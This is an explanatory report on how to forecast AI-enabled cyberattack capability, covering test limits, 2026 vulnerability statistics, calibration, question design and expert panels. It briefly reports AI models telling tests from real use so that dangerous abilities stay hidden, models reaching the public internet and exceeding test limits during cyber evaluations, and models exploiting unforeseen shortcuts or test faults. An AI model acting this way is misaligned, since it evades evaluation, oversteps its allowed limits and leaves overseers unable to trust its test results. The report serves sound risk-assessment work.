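# Calibrating Expert Forecasts of AI-Enabled Cyberattack Capability

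## What is being forecast, and what calibration means

A forecast of AI-enabled cyberattack capability gives probabilities for what attackers will be able to do with AI, by when, and with how much harm. Governments want such forecasts to plan their defences, and AI companies want them to decide when a new model needs extra safeguards. Official bodies also publish their own. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. In November 2026 its head went further, warning in the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

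People who run forecasting exercises mostly recruit domain experts, who work in cybersecurity or on AI's effects on it, and superforecasters, who forecast unusually accurately in past tournaments but usually have no background in the subject. Asking either group for a probability is different from polling them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 57% of experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. That figure is the share of respondents who held a view, not the probability of an event, so later events couldn't show it to be right or wrong.

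Forecasts often bear on a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that commits a company to precautions once a model reaches it. For instance, OpenAI rates a model as "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This definition concerns harm in the world, but before release a company has mostly test results, so someone has to judge how far those results imply that the model could contribute to such harm. Companies sometimes act before they can judge this confidently. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a company applies a threshold this way, precautions can take effect even if the probability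 that the model has reached it is well below one half, so the difference between 5% and 20% may matter more to the decision than the difference between 60% and 90%.

### Four meanings of "capability"

The word covers at least four different things in this debate: a test score, uplift, use and damage.

A test score measures how well an AI system does on set tasks under set conditions. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than with the tools already available. It has to be stated for a particular kind of attacker, because a system that helps a novice a great deal may do little for a government's hackers. Researchers measure it by comparing how people do on the same task with and without the AI system.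 Use is whether attackers adopt the system, and damage is what their victims lose. Use depends on the system's price, its safeguards and whether attackers' old methods still work well enough.

Take an invented panel and an invented model. The panel gives 90% that the model will solve a certain practice network by next June. If it does, the panel gives 60% that a trial will show moderately skilled people getting through such networks twice as fast with its help. If the trial comes out that way, the panel gives 50% that a criminal group will use the model against a hospital within a year, and if a group does so, 10% that the hospital will have to close for more than a week. The last three figures are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities given on the assumption that some other stated event has happened. Multiplying all four gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.027, a little under 3%. A minister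 who heard "90%" and pictured closed hospitals would be out by a factor of more than thirty. (The 3% covers only this one route. A hospital could also close after an attack with a different model, or with no AI at all, so the total chance is higher.)

Even careful official writing can use "capability" in more than one sense. In November 2026 the NCSC wrote that a family of AI attack tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". The same blog post credits the tools with "an uplift in capability", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Both statements can be true, because the tools do nothing that a typical attacker could not already do, but they do it faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. Two experts who read "capability" in these two ways could agree on every fact and still give very different probabilities.

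### Why tests overstate and understate the risk

Test scores are the most plentiful evidence, and they can be wrong in either direction.

Several things make scores overstate real ability. A model may have seen the test questions in its training data. Most evaluations also test isolated skills, whereas a real attack needs a long sequence of steps that all work. Bengio and colleagues add that results from tests in which the model can read a program's source code do not reliably apply when the attacker can't see it. Scores also depend on the difficulty of the test. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking competition but then solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

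Tests can also understate a model's ability, because testers may fail to draw out what it can do. Outside groups have reportedly got stronger cyber performance from some models than pre-release tests had shown by adding scaffolding, software around the model that helps it use tools and keep track of its work. When a model is tested alone, getting stuck counts as a failure, even if a human could easily have helped it past the obstacle. Real attackers can provide that help. Models also now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not appear in testing at all.

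There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Which one dominates depends on the model, the test and the assumed attacker, so a forecaster can't correct for them by lowering every score by a fixed percentage.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest practice range built by the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), nobody had planted a flaw in the range for the models to find. That removes one of the usual reasons for discounting such a result. The result is still a test score, so how much the same models would add to what a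 given criminal group can do, and when such a group could get hold of them, need separate forecasts.

### The position in December 2026

AI now finds software flaws in very large numbers. On 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws recorded since January. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to causes other than AI: the bodies that number flaws are clearing backlogs, and some open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny.

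The rise exceeded professional forecasts. In June, the forecasting group at FIRST, an international association of security response teams, raised its projection for the year to about 66,000 vulnerabilities (Gamblin and Leverett (2026), *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update*). By mid-November, the count was already about 50% higher than that.

AI-assisted attacks have risen as well. The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in them since September. It added that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

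Yet the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%, according to VulnCheck's November figures, which Cornelißen reports. This is weaker evidence than it seems that all the discovery has changed little, partly because of how VulnCheck calculates the share. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) divides the number of flaws that became known as exploited in a period by the number published in that period. Many of the exploited flaws are older, so 1.4% is not the chance that a newly published flaw will be exploited. Of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, VulnCheck found that 422, or 1%, were exploited, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide the two counts because more organisations may now issue flaw numbers, which raises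 the number of published flaws without raising the number exploited.

The ratio is also steady only over a short period. It fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026 because the number of published flaws grew much faster than the number of exploited ones (45% against 10% in the latest half-year). Even if the ratio stayed constant, the number of exploited flaws would double when the number of published flaws doubled (1.4% of 50,000 is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400). Garrity also warns that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so it is too early to know how many of this year's flaws will be exploited. The median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

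The most direct evidence on AI in that analysis is that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws people had found with AI assistance. That is 1.3%, about the rate for flaws in general. So far, flaws found with AI don't seem especially attractive to attackers, although 14 is a small number of cases to judge from.

Google's count is less reassuring. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company's threat researchers recorded an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, a rise of about 70%. VulnCheck counted 495 in the first half of 2026, or more than 80 a month. The two organisations evidently define an exploited flaw differently, so a forecast of "the number of exploited flaws" has no definite meaning unless it specifies whose list will be used to settle it.

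Timing partly explains how attacks can rise markedly while the exploited share stays flat, since VulnCheck's detailed analysis stops in June and the NCSC's rise begins in September. The rest of the explanation is probably that the two sources measure different things. The NCSC's examples include a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, which are setup mistakes that normally never get a flaw number. A numbered flaw also counts only once, whether attackers use it against one victim or ten thousand. Attacks could therefore multiply while the 1.4% hardly changes. It is also uncertain how much of any rise is due to AI, because Bengio and colleagues note that incident reports rarely allow confident attribution and that better detection can make attacks appear more frequent.

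### Calibration and discrimination

Because the evidence is so mixed, anyone using a forecast needs a way to judge the forecaster. Two properties matter, calibration and discrimination, and people often confuse them. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

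An invented example shows the difference. Three forecasters answer the same ten questions, each about whether some event will happen by a set date. Five of the events happen.

| Question | Did it happen? | Ana | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | Yes | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | Yes | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 4 | Yes | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 5 | No | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 6 | Yes | 50% | 20% | 30% |
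| 7 | No | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | No | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 9 | No | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | No | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated because she gave each of ten events a 50% chance and five of them happened. But she has no discrimination, meaning that she gave the events that happened the same probability as those that didn't. Her forecasts therefore don't help in deciding which of the ten to prepare for.

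Ben is perfectly calibrated too, because four of his five 80% events happened and so did one of his five 20% events. He also discriminates, giving an average of 68% to the events that happened and 32% to those that did not.

Cora discriminates best of the three, since she gave every event that happened a higher probability than every event that did not. But her calibration is poor. Everything she put at 30% happened and nothing she put at 10% did, and her average forecast was 20% when half the events occurred.

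Suppose an agency takes precautions whenever a forecast reaches 50%. With Ana, it prepares for every event. With Ben, it prepares for five events, four of which happen, and fails to prepare for one other that happens. With Cora, it never prepares, although she was the best at separating the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Cora's fault is easier to correct than Ana's, because anyone with a long enough record of Cora's forecasts could learn to read her 30% as something much higher, but no adjustment can recover a distinction that Ana never made. Measures such as the Brier score improve with both calibration and the ability to tell events apart, so a single score does not show which of the two a forecaster lacks.

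Ten questions are far too few to judge a real forecaster's calibration. Even if the events a forecaster gives an 80% chance do happen 80% of the time, three or fewer will happen in about a quarter of sets of five. Telling good calibration from luck takes at least dozens of settled questions. In this field, a forecaster's record will consist largely of questions about test scores, since these are numerous and settle within months. Such a record is weak evidence about the same person's forecasts of damage, because someone can know well how fast models improve on tests but have little idea what criminals will do with those models.

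## Writing questions that can be settled

In a RAND interview, *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), the researcher William Marcellino predicted that 2026 would be the year when "we have a massive cybersecurity incident". Nobody can score that prediction, because two people could agree about everything that happened in 2026 and still disagree about whether any of it was massive. A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding the answer. They have to specify what to measure, which models and attackers count, how much effort and which tools to allow, when the deadline falls, who decides the answer, and what to do if the measure is no longer available.

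### What to measure

Questions about benchmark scores are the easiest to settle. Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and a model either solves a task or doesn't. Results also come quickly. But benchmark scores don't directly measure harm, and models can become too capable for a benchmark to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For these estimates, UK AISI caps the amount of text a model can process on each task. It reports that without the cap, models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

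Thresholds that companies declare are closer to real decisions, but the forecaster then has to predict the company's behavior as well as the model's ability. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a safety document for one of its products, describes a High cyber capability as one that "removes bottlenecks" by automating attacks, and OpenAI itself judges when a model has reached that level. Expectations about companies affected answers in a survey by the publisher AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, many of those who explained their Cybench forecasts expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, so their forecasts reflected views about publicity as well as hacking ability.

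Uplift studies come closest to measuring what a government usually wants to know, but they are slow and expensive, and a question about one can't be settled if nobody runs it. It is safest to ask about uplift only when someone has already funded a particular trial and published its design. Otherwise, a forecaster may give a low probability just because they doubt anyone will run the study.

The public cares about incidents, but they are hard to count because victims may keep quiet and investigators may never learn whether the attacker used AI. Reported losses are easier to count because official totals come out every year. The FBI's figure for cyber-enabled crime was $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that used this figure. However,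 the total includes crimes that didn't involve AI, and many respondents expected deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, to drive future losses, so a forecast of this figure is largely a forecast of fraud.

Some measures are too vague to settle a forecasting question. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it kills over a million people, costs over $100 billion, or is "intangible" but on the scale of a whole civilisation, such as a breakdown of democratic norms. The first two criteria are numerical, but two people could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the third was met. That matters little in a survey of opinion, but it makes the third criterion unsuitable for a question that will be scored.

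When an outcome can be measured as a quantity, asking forecasters to estimate it is often better than asking a yes-or-no question. Chris Adams, an experienced forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, thinks midrange quantitative forecasts give more useful insights than binary questions about rare events. If ten rare events all fail to happen, there is little evidence for whether 2% or 6% was the better forecast. If forecasters estimate annual losses instead, each year's figure shows how far off each of them was.

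### Which models, which attackers and how much effort

In a forecasting question, "an AI system" could mean a model that a company is still testing privately, one that anyone can pay to use, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so the answer can shift by about half a year depending on which kind is meant. A company deciding on its own safeguards needs to ask about its unreleased models. Open-weight models may matter more for a question about criminals, since no company can cut off access to them.

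One adjective can determine how a forecasting question resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the *initial* public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count because both models had already been released. The institute was right to keep to its wording, because changing a rule after the event makes the forecasts meaningless. But a reader who wanted to know when governments would start blocking powerful models would probably say that it had just happened. The wording "restrict the release or continued availability" would have covered the directive.

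Question writers should also define the attacker and allow for cases where there isn't one. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during external cyber evaluations and went beyond the intended limits of the test. Question writers should specify in the criteria whether serious damage caused that way, with nobody intending an attack, would count as an AI-enabled cyberattack.

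Whether a model counts as capable of an attack can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 runs, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. By this result, GPT-5.5 can complete the attack if one success is enough, but not if it must succeed in most runs. A model with a true success rate of 20% has a 20% chance of passing in one attempt and an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten.

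For one of its coding benchmarks, AI Digest accepted only first-attempt scores. Binksmith and colleagues therefore excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for its o3 model, which was the best of five attempts. Despite this rule, Epoch AI's later write-up lists 71.7% as the starting score for people who answered after the o3 announcement.

The computing budget matters as much as the number of attempts. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). For the most capable models, the estimated time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. No model tested could finish a particular practice network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A forecast that time horizons will reach ten hours can be true or false depending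 on the token budget, which many questions don't state.

Testing methods also change between reports. The September 2024 edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* gives the final version of o1-preview a score of 7.3% on professional-level hacking challenges and 0% on college-level ones. The December 2024 edition gives the same model 16% and 25%, also with 12 attempts per task. OpenAI attributes the change to an updated evaluation method. A forecast that the best professional-level score would double by the end of the year could therefore have come true without any model improving.

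Defining what counts as a solution also helps. OpenAI noted in September that most of its two models' solutions were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. Those should probably count, since a real attacker can take shortcuts too, but a model that exploits a fault in the test equipment has shown a different capability.

### Deadlines and starting figures

A question needs two dates, one for the event and one for the evidence. AI Digest asked about the best scores as of 31 December 2025, but testing a new model often continues after its release. Epoch AI first gave the final result on OSWorld, a test of computer use, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks, the final score came from a model that testers had run on only five of them. A better rule would have counted models released by 31 December with results published by, say,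 the end of March.

Respondents also need accurate information about current AI performance. AI Digest told them that the best score on Cybench was 35%. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published on 18 December 2024, reported that o1 had scored 45% on the same 40 tasks when the US AI Safety Institute tested it. The survey had opened on 30 November, so the 35% figure was defensible at first but out of date for the survey's last month. Binksmith and colleagues say they weren't aware of the test.

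The mistake could have lowered the forecasts considerably. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the 35% respondents were shown. If they made their forecasts by adding an expected gain to that figure, the correct one would have raised the median to 72%, halfway between 62% and the eventual result of 82%. Nobody knows how many reasoned that way, and some may have looked up the newer result.

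The same NIST page is a warning against relying on one benchmark to identify the best model. On the 40 public tasks, o1 beat the strongest comparison model by 45% to 35%. On the easier tasks in a separate set run by the UK institute, it lost by 36% to 46%. (NIST cautions that smaller differences may be within the margin of error.)

AI Digest's revenue question had a similar fault. It gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of the year. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have answered $14.1 billion starting from the first figure and $19.2 billion starting from the second.

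Even a published rating can be misreported. Binksmith and colleagues write that OpenAI had rated o1-preview Medium on cybersecurity and Low on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Epoch AI reports Low on cybersecurity and Medium on CBRN, which both editions of OpenAI's system card confirm. The error seems to be in the write-up, because AI Digest had asked whether a model would reach Medium on cybersecurity, which would have made little sense if o1-preview already had.

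All of these errors are easy to prevent. The organiser can put a date and a source beside every starting figure, check the figures again while the survey is open, and record which version each person saw so that early respondents can revise their forecasts.

### Who decides, and what if the measure disappears

AI Digest tied four of its questions to OpenAI's risk ratings, but OpenAI replaced the framework behind those ratings in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now tracks three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer tracks persuasion, and it has narrowed CBRN to biological and chemical risks. The change didn't affect the cybersecurity and model autonomy questions because OpenAI's models had already reached Medium on both.

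Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that the persuasion and CBRN questions would both resolve as ambiguous. The persuasion question ended without an answer, but Epoch AI lists the CBRN question as "Yes", quotes the old definition of High, and says that GPT-5.2 seems to have met it. That reading is reasonable, but it changes the criterion from "OpenAI reports a High rating" to "a model meets the old definition of High". The median respondent had given 30%, so a decision made after the forecasts were in gave them a poor score on this question instead of no score.

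A fallback written in advance would have avoided this. The rules could require keeping a copy of the original definition and, if the company changes its framework, using the successor category only if its definition is at least as demanding. Otherwise, a named panel would judge whether any model met the original definition. If the panel couldn't tell, the question would be canceled.

Whoever settles a question should have no stake in the answer. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of settling AI Digest's questions and chose the scoring method, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It is better still if the person settling the questions doesn't forecast. A question that runs to 2030 should also name a second organisation to settle it, in case the first closes. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting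 platform, has shut down, and its archive lists 409 published questions but only 298 scored ones, though the closure may not explain the whole gap.

Some organisers let a future panel vote on the answer. That works, but people are then forecasting the panel's vote. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that AI will transform cybercrime by 2030, and thinks a panel would recognise this 90% of the time if it happened and wrongly report it 15% of the time if it didn't. Her forecast of the vote should be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30. Reporting that 30% as her probability that AI will transform cybercrime would overstate her actual estimate by half.

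### A state attack on infrastructure

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened on 19 December 2025 with unusually thorough criteria. The attack had to make substantial use of AI, a credible body had to attribute it to a state or a state-linked group, and it had to disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 listed countries. All of this had to happen before 1 July 2026. The question closed on that day and resolved "No", with the crowd's final forecast at 4%.

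Several clauses were lenient. AI use could count as substantial if the attackers sent AI-written phishing messages or if any credible report called the attack "AI-assisted". A two-hour outage or a $1 million loss was enough disruption. Attribution required only a formal assessment, made with reasonable confidence, by a G20 government, a national cyber agency or a major security company.

The list of countries included Russia but excluded Poland by name, and Ukraine wasn't on it. A Ukrainian state attack on a Russian power station could therefore have settled the question as "Yes", even if the attribution came from the Russian government, provided others found it credible. A Russian attack on a Polish or Ukrainian power station could not have done so.

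Ten days after the question opened, attackers struck wind farms, solar farms and a large heat and power plant in Poland. The attack fell outside the question's geographic scope, but it is a useful test of the other clauses. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security company ESET (2026) attributed the attack to a different Russian group, Sandworm, with medium confidence. Both groups have ties to the Russian state, so either account would have satisfied the attribution clause, but a question about which group was responsible would have had two conflicting answers.

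The AI clause is less clear. Analysts believe that an AI tool may have generated part of one of the malicious programs, according to Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*. It is uncertain whether possible use of AI in part of one program counts as substantial. The disruption clause is also arguable, because the attackers cut communications at some sites, yet ESET knew of no successful disruption.

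The facts also came out slowly. The attributions took about a month, and CERT Polska investigated for more than three months before reporting that the attack had affected a second heat and power plant. Because the RAND question required attribution before the deadline and allowed no extra time, an attack in June would have had little chance of counting. With a typical delay of three months, a question that seems to cover six months of attacks effectively covers about three.

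Secrecy pushes such questions towards "No" for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state will carry out an attack of this kind during the period. If one does, there is a 60% chance that the disruption becomes public, then a 50% chance that somebody attributes it in time, and then a 40% chance that a credible report mentions AI. The chance of a "Yes" is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2.4%. So the crowd's 4% could reflect a belief that these attacks are rare, or that they are fairly likely but mostly hidden. The "No" means only that nobody had publicly established such an attack by 1 July.

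Allowing another year for evidence would reduce the bias, and so would dropping the attribution clause when the user doesn't need it. A hospital planning for outages, for example, probably doesn't need it. A government running a private exercise could also let officials with access to classified reports settle the question.

### Rewriting a vague question

A 2025 Metaculus question asked whether there would be a large-scale cyberattack before 2026 with generative AI playing "an important causal role". It drew three forecasters and a forecast of 19%. Its title alone defines neither "large-scale" nor "important causal role", and the second is harder to define. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, applies a strict test, under which the attack "shouldn't be possible without the AI involvement". Investigators can rarely establish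 this, because skilled people with enough time could have done most of what an AI system did. The RAND wording, by contrast, is so loose that almost anything would qualify.

A usable version for a UK health planner might split the question in two:

- **Part A.** Will a single cyberattack that begins in 2027 cause UK hospitals to postpone at least 1,000 appointments or operations? Health service figures published by 30 June 2028 decide.
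- **Part B.** If so, will a public report state that the attackers probably used generative AI for at least one stage of the attack other than writing messages? The report must come from the NCSC, the health service or a company that investigated the attack, and appear by 31 December 2028.
- **Who counts.** Any attacker counts, including an AI system that nobody told to attack. No one has to identify the group responsible.
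- **Who decides.** Three named people who have not forecast settle disputes by majority and publish their reasons.
- **If evidence is missing.** If the health service stops publishing figures, the three use hospitals' own statements, and cancel the question if those are too thin. If the attack happens but no report says whether the attackers used AI, Part B is "undetermined", not "No".

The question no longer needs to specify the number of attempts or the computing budget, because the attackers will have chosen those themselves. It is also much narrower than before, so an organiser who also cares about banks or power grids needs to write more questions. Allowing "undetermined" as an answer has a drawback too, because the settled cases will be unrepresentative if investigators mostly publish on unusual attacks. But Part A will have a clear answer even when Part B doesn't.

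### When to make a question conditional

Part B is a conditional question because it applies only if the attack in Part A happens. Conditional questions are needed when a decision depends on an event that may not occur, or when a single number would not show what experts disagree about.

Two hypothetical experts, Dev and Eva, both expect $60 billion in reported cybercrime losses in 2031. Dev gives rapid AI progress an 80% chance, and expects losses of $64 billion with it and $44 billion without. Eva gives it a 20% chance, and expects $100 billion with it and $50 billion without. Weighted by probability, both forecasts average $60 billion, but Eva thinks rapid progress would add $50 billion to losses, while Dev thinks it would add $20 billion. The shared average doesn't show this disagreement, and their advice will diverge sharply if rapid progress arrives.

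When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast FBI-reported losses in 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, about 52% more. The difference doesn't isolate AI's effect on crime, because a world with rapid progress might also have more online commerce or better fraud reporting. The institute says the comparison only "partially" identifies the added risk.

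The condition in a conditional forecast needs resolution criteria as careful as those for the outcome. In the institute's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. If the real world lands in between, as it easily could, neither forecast can be scored. At most one of them can ever be scored, so a conditional survey needs more questions than an ordinary one to evaluate its forecasters equally well.

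Panels have limited patience, so the organiser has to pick conditions that matter. In a project on trees of conditional questions from May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute addressed this using "value of information", a measure of how useful it would be to learn the answer. A rough version is the average of how far each possible answer would move the forecast, weighted by the probability of that answer. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 10%. One condition has a 50% chance of occurring, and would raise the chance of an attack to 12% if it occurs and lower it to 8% if it doesn't, an average move of 2 points. Another has only a 10% chance of occurring, but would raise the figure to 50% if it occurs and lower it to about 5.6% if it doesn't. The average move is then about 8 points (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 4.4), so the less likely condition is the better one to ask about.

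## Choosing a panel and collecting its estimates

Forecasting what attackers will do with AI requires knowing about attacks, applying that knowledge to a situation nobody has seen before, and expressing the result as a number. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) treat these as separate kinds of expertise, since a person can be strong in one and weak in another. An organiser therefore needs people with different strengths and a way of collecting their estimates that catches misunderstandings early.

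### Whom to recruit

Domain experts may know what usually holds criminals back, or whether a practice task resembles real work, but many have never had a forecast scored. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from domain experts among the obstacles to modelling AI risk.

Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but may know little about cyberattacks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the label for people who finished in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on a public forecasting site. Both contests were largely about geopolitics, so a good record in them shows skill at weighing evidence and stating probabilities, but not an understanding of whether solving a particular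 hacking task would matter to a criminal.

Organisers who want to ask only the best experts may struggle to identify them in advance. To test whether this is possible, Hemming and colleagues had 76 people estimate 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish density and water temperature, and compared the answers with later measurements. Years of experience, self-rated knowledge, job title, employer and age did not predict accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not the ones their peers had recommended.

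Peer recommendation was also biased toward men. Participants named 85 men and 37 women as experts. After the researchers standardized everyone's ranges to 80% confidence, men's ranges contained the truth 61% of the time and women's 81%, though women's ranges were somewhat wider. Most participants had a relevant professional background, so the study mainly compared experts with other experts and doesn't show that people without expertise would do as well. It also concerned ecology rather than cybersecurity.

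Most of the experts an organiser invites are likely to decline or drop out. SaferAI, which researches AI risk management, invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity to a pilot study, of whom 11 accepted and seven finished (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). For its main study, it approached 43 experts and nine agreed to take part (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*).

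People who volunteer weeks of their time to study AI-enabled attacks probably think such attacks are worth worrying about, so their estimates may be too high. An easy check is to send one short question to everyone invited, including those who decline the full exercise, and compare the answers of those who take part with the answers of those who don't. Employers may also bias estimates. Staff at AI companies may know about unreleased models, but their companies gain or lose from how dangerous those models seem. Security companies sell protection against the attacks their staff would be forecasting.

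Pay also affects who takes part. Participants in the pilot received $200 if they could accept payment. That is little for a consultant who charges several hundred dollars an hour, so a small flat fee favours people whose employers let them take part during working hours.

Evidence is mixed on whether paying for accuracy improves forecasts. Schaak et al. found that neither a prize for the best prediction nor accuracy payments to randomly chosen participants made a significant difference. In surveys of expected inflation, by contrast, paying for accuracy reduced people's upward bias by 3.4 percentage points. Rewarding only first place can also discourage honesty, because a panellist may have a better chance of winning with an extreme estimate than with an honest one.

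### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a model for a large standing panel. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It surveys its members every month. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, so the institute can compare the groups.

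Murphy and colleagues say they targeted prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. That suits a project meant to tell policymakers what such experts think, but credentials like prominence did not predict accuracy in the reef study.

In the first three surveys, economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups. Superforecasters mostly agreed with these experts but expected slightly less progress. Differences between individuals accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. For a panel like this one, having enough people may therefore matter more than carefully balancing the professions.

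A standing panel can also answer the same question again. If an organiser recruits new people each year, a change in the median may only reflect a change in who took part. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel revisited a question from its first survey for the first time.

LEAP has two limits as a template for cyber forecasting. Its four categories of expert don't include cybersecurity, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on a whole survey, which isn't long enough to work through the stages of an attack. An organiser could copy its structure, add a cybersecurity group, and send the hardest questions to a smaller panel with more time.

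Published reports can also misdescribe a panel's answers. The institute asked the panel what percentage of LEAP members would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a "rapid" AI scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario. It changed the wording after readers pointed out that a forecast of members' votes is not a probability of the scenario itself.

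### Delphi and IDEA

The most established way to question a small panel is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert receives a briefing and privately writes estimates and reasons. A facilitator then circulates a summary of the answers and arguments without names, and the experts revise their estimates. The process repeats until the estimates stop changing much or the planned rounds run out. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, although panellists can still shift their estimates towards the group's to fit in.

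A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz (2026) in *Scalable Delphi*. In cyber forecasting, the best models may change during that time.

The IDEA protocol is a shorter variant, named after its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and answers privately.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's answers, usually without names, and talk about their reasons with a facilitator.
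3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second and final answer.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the final answers with a formula.

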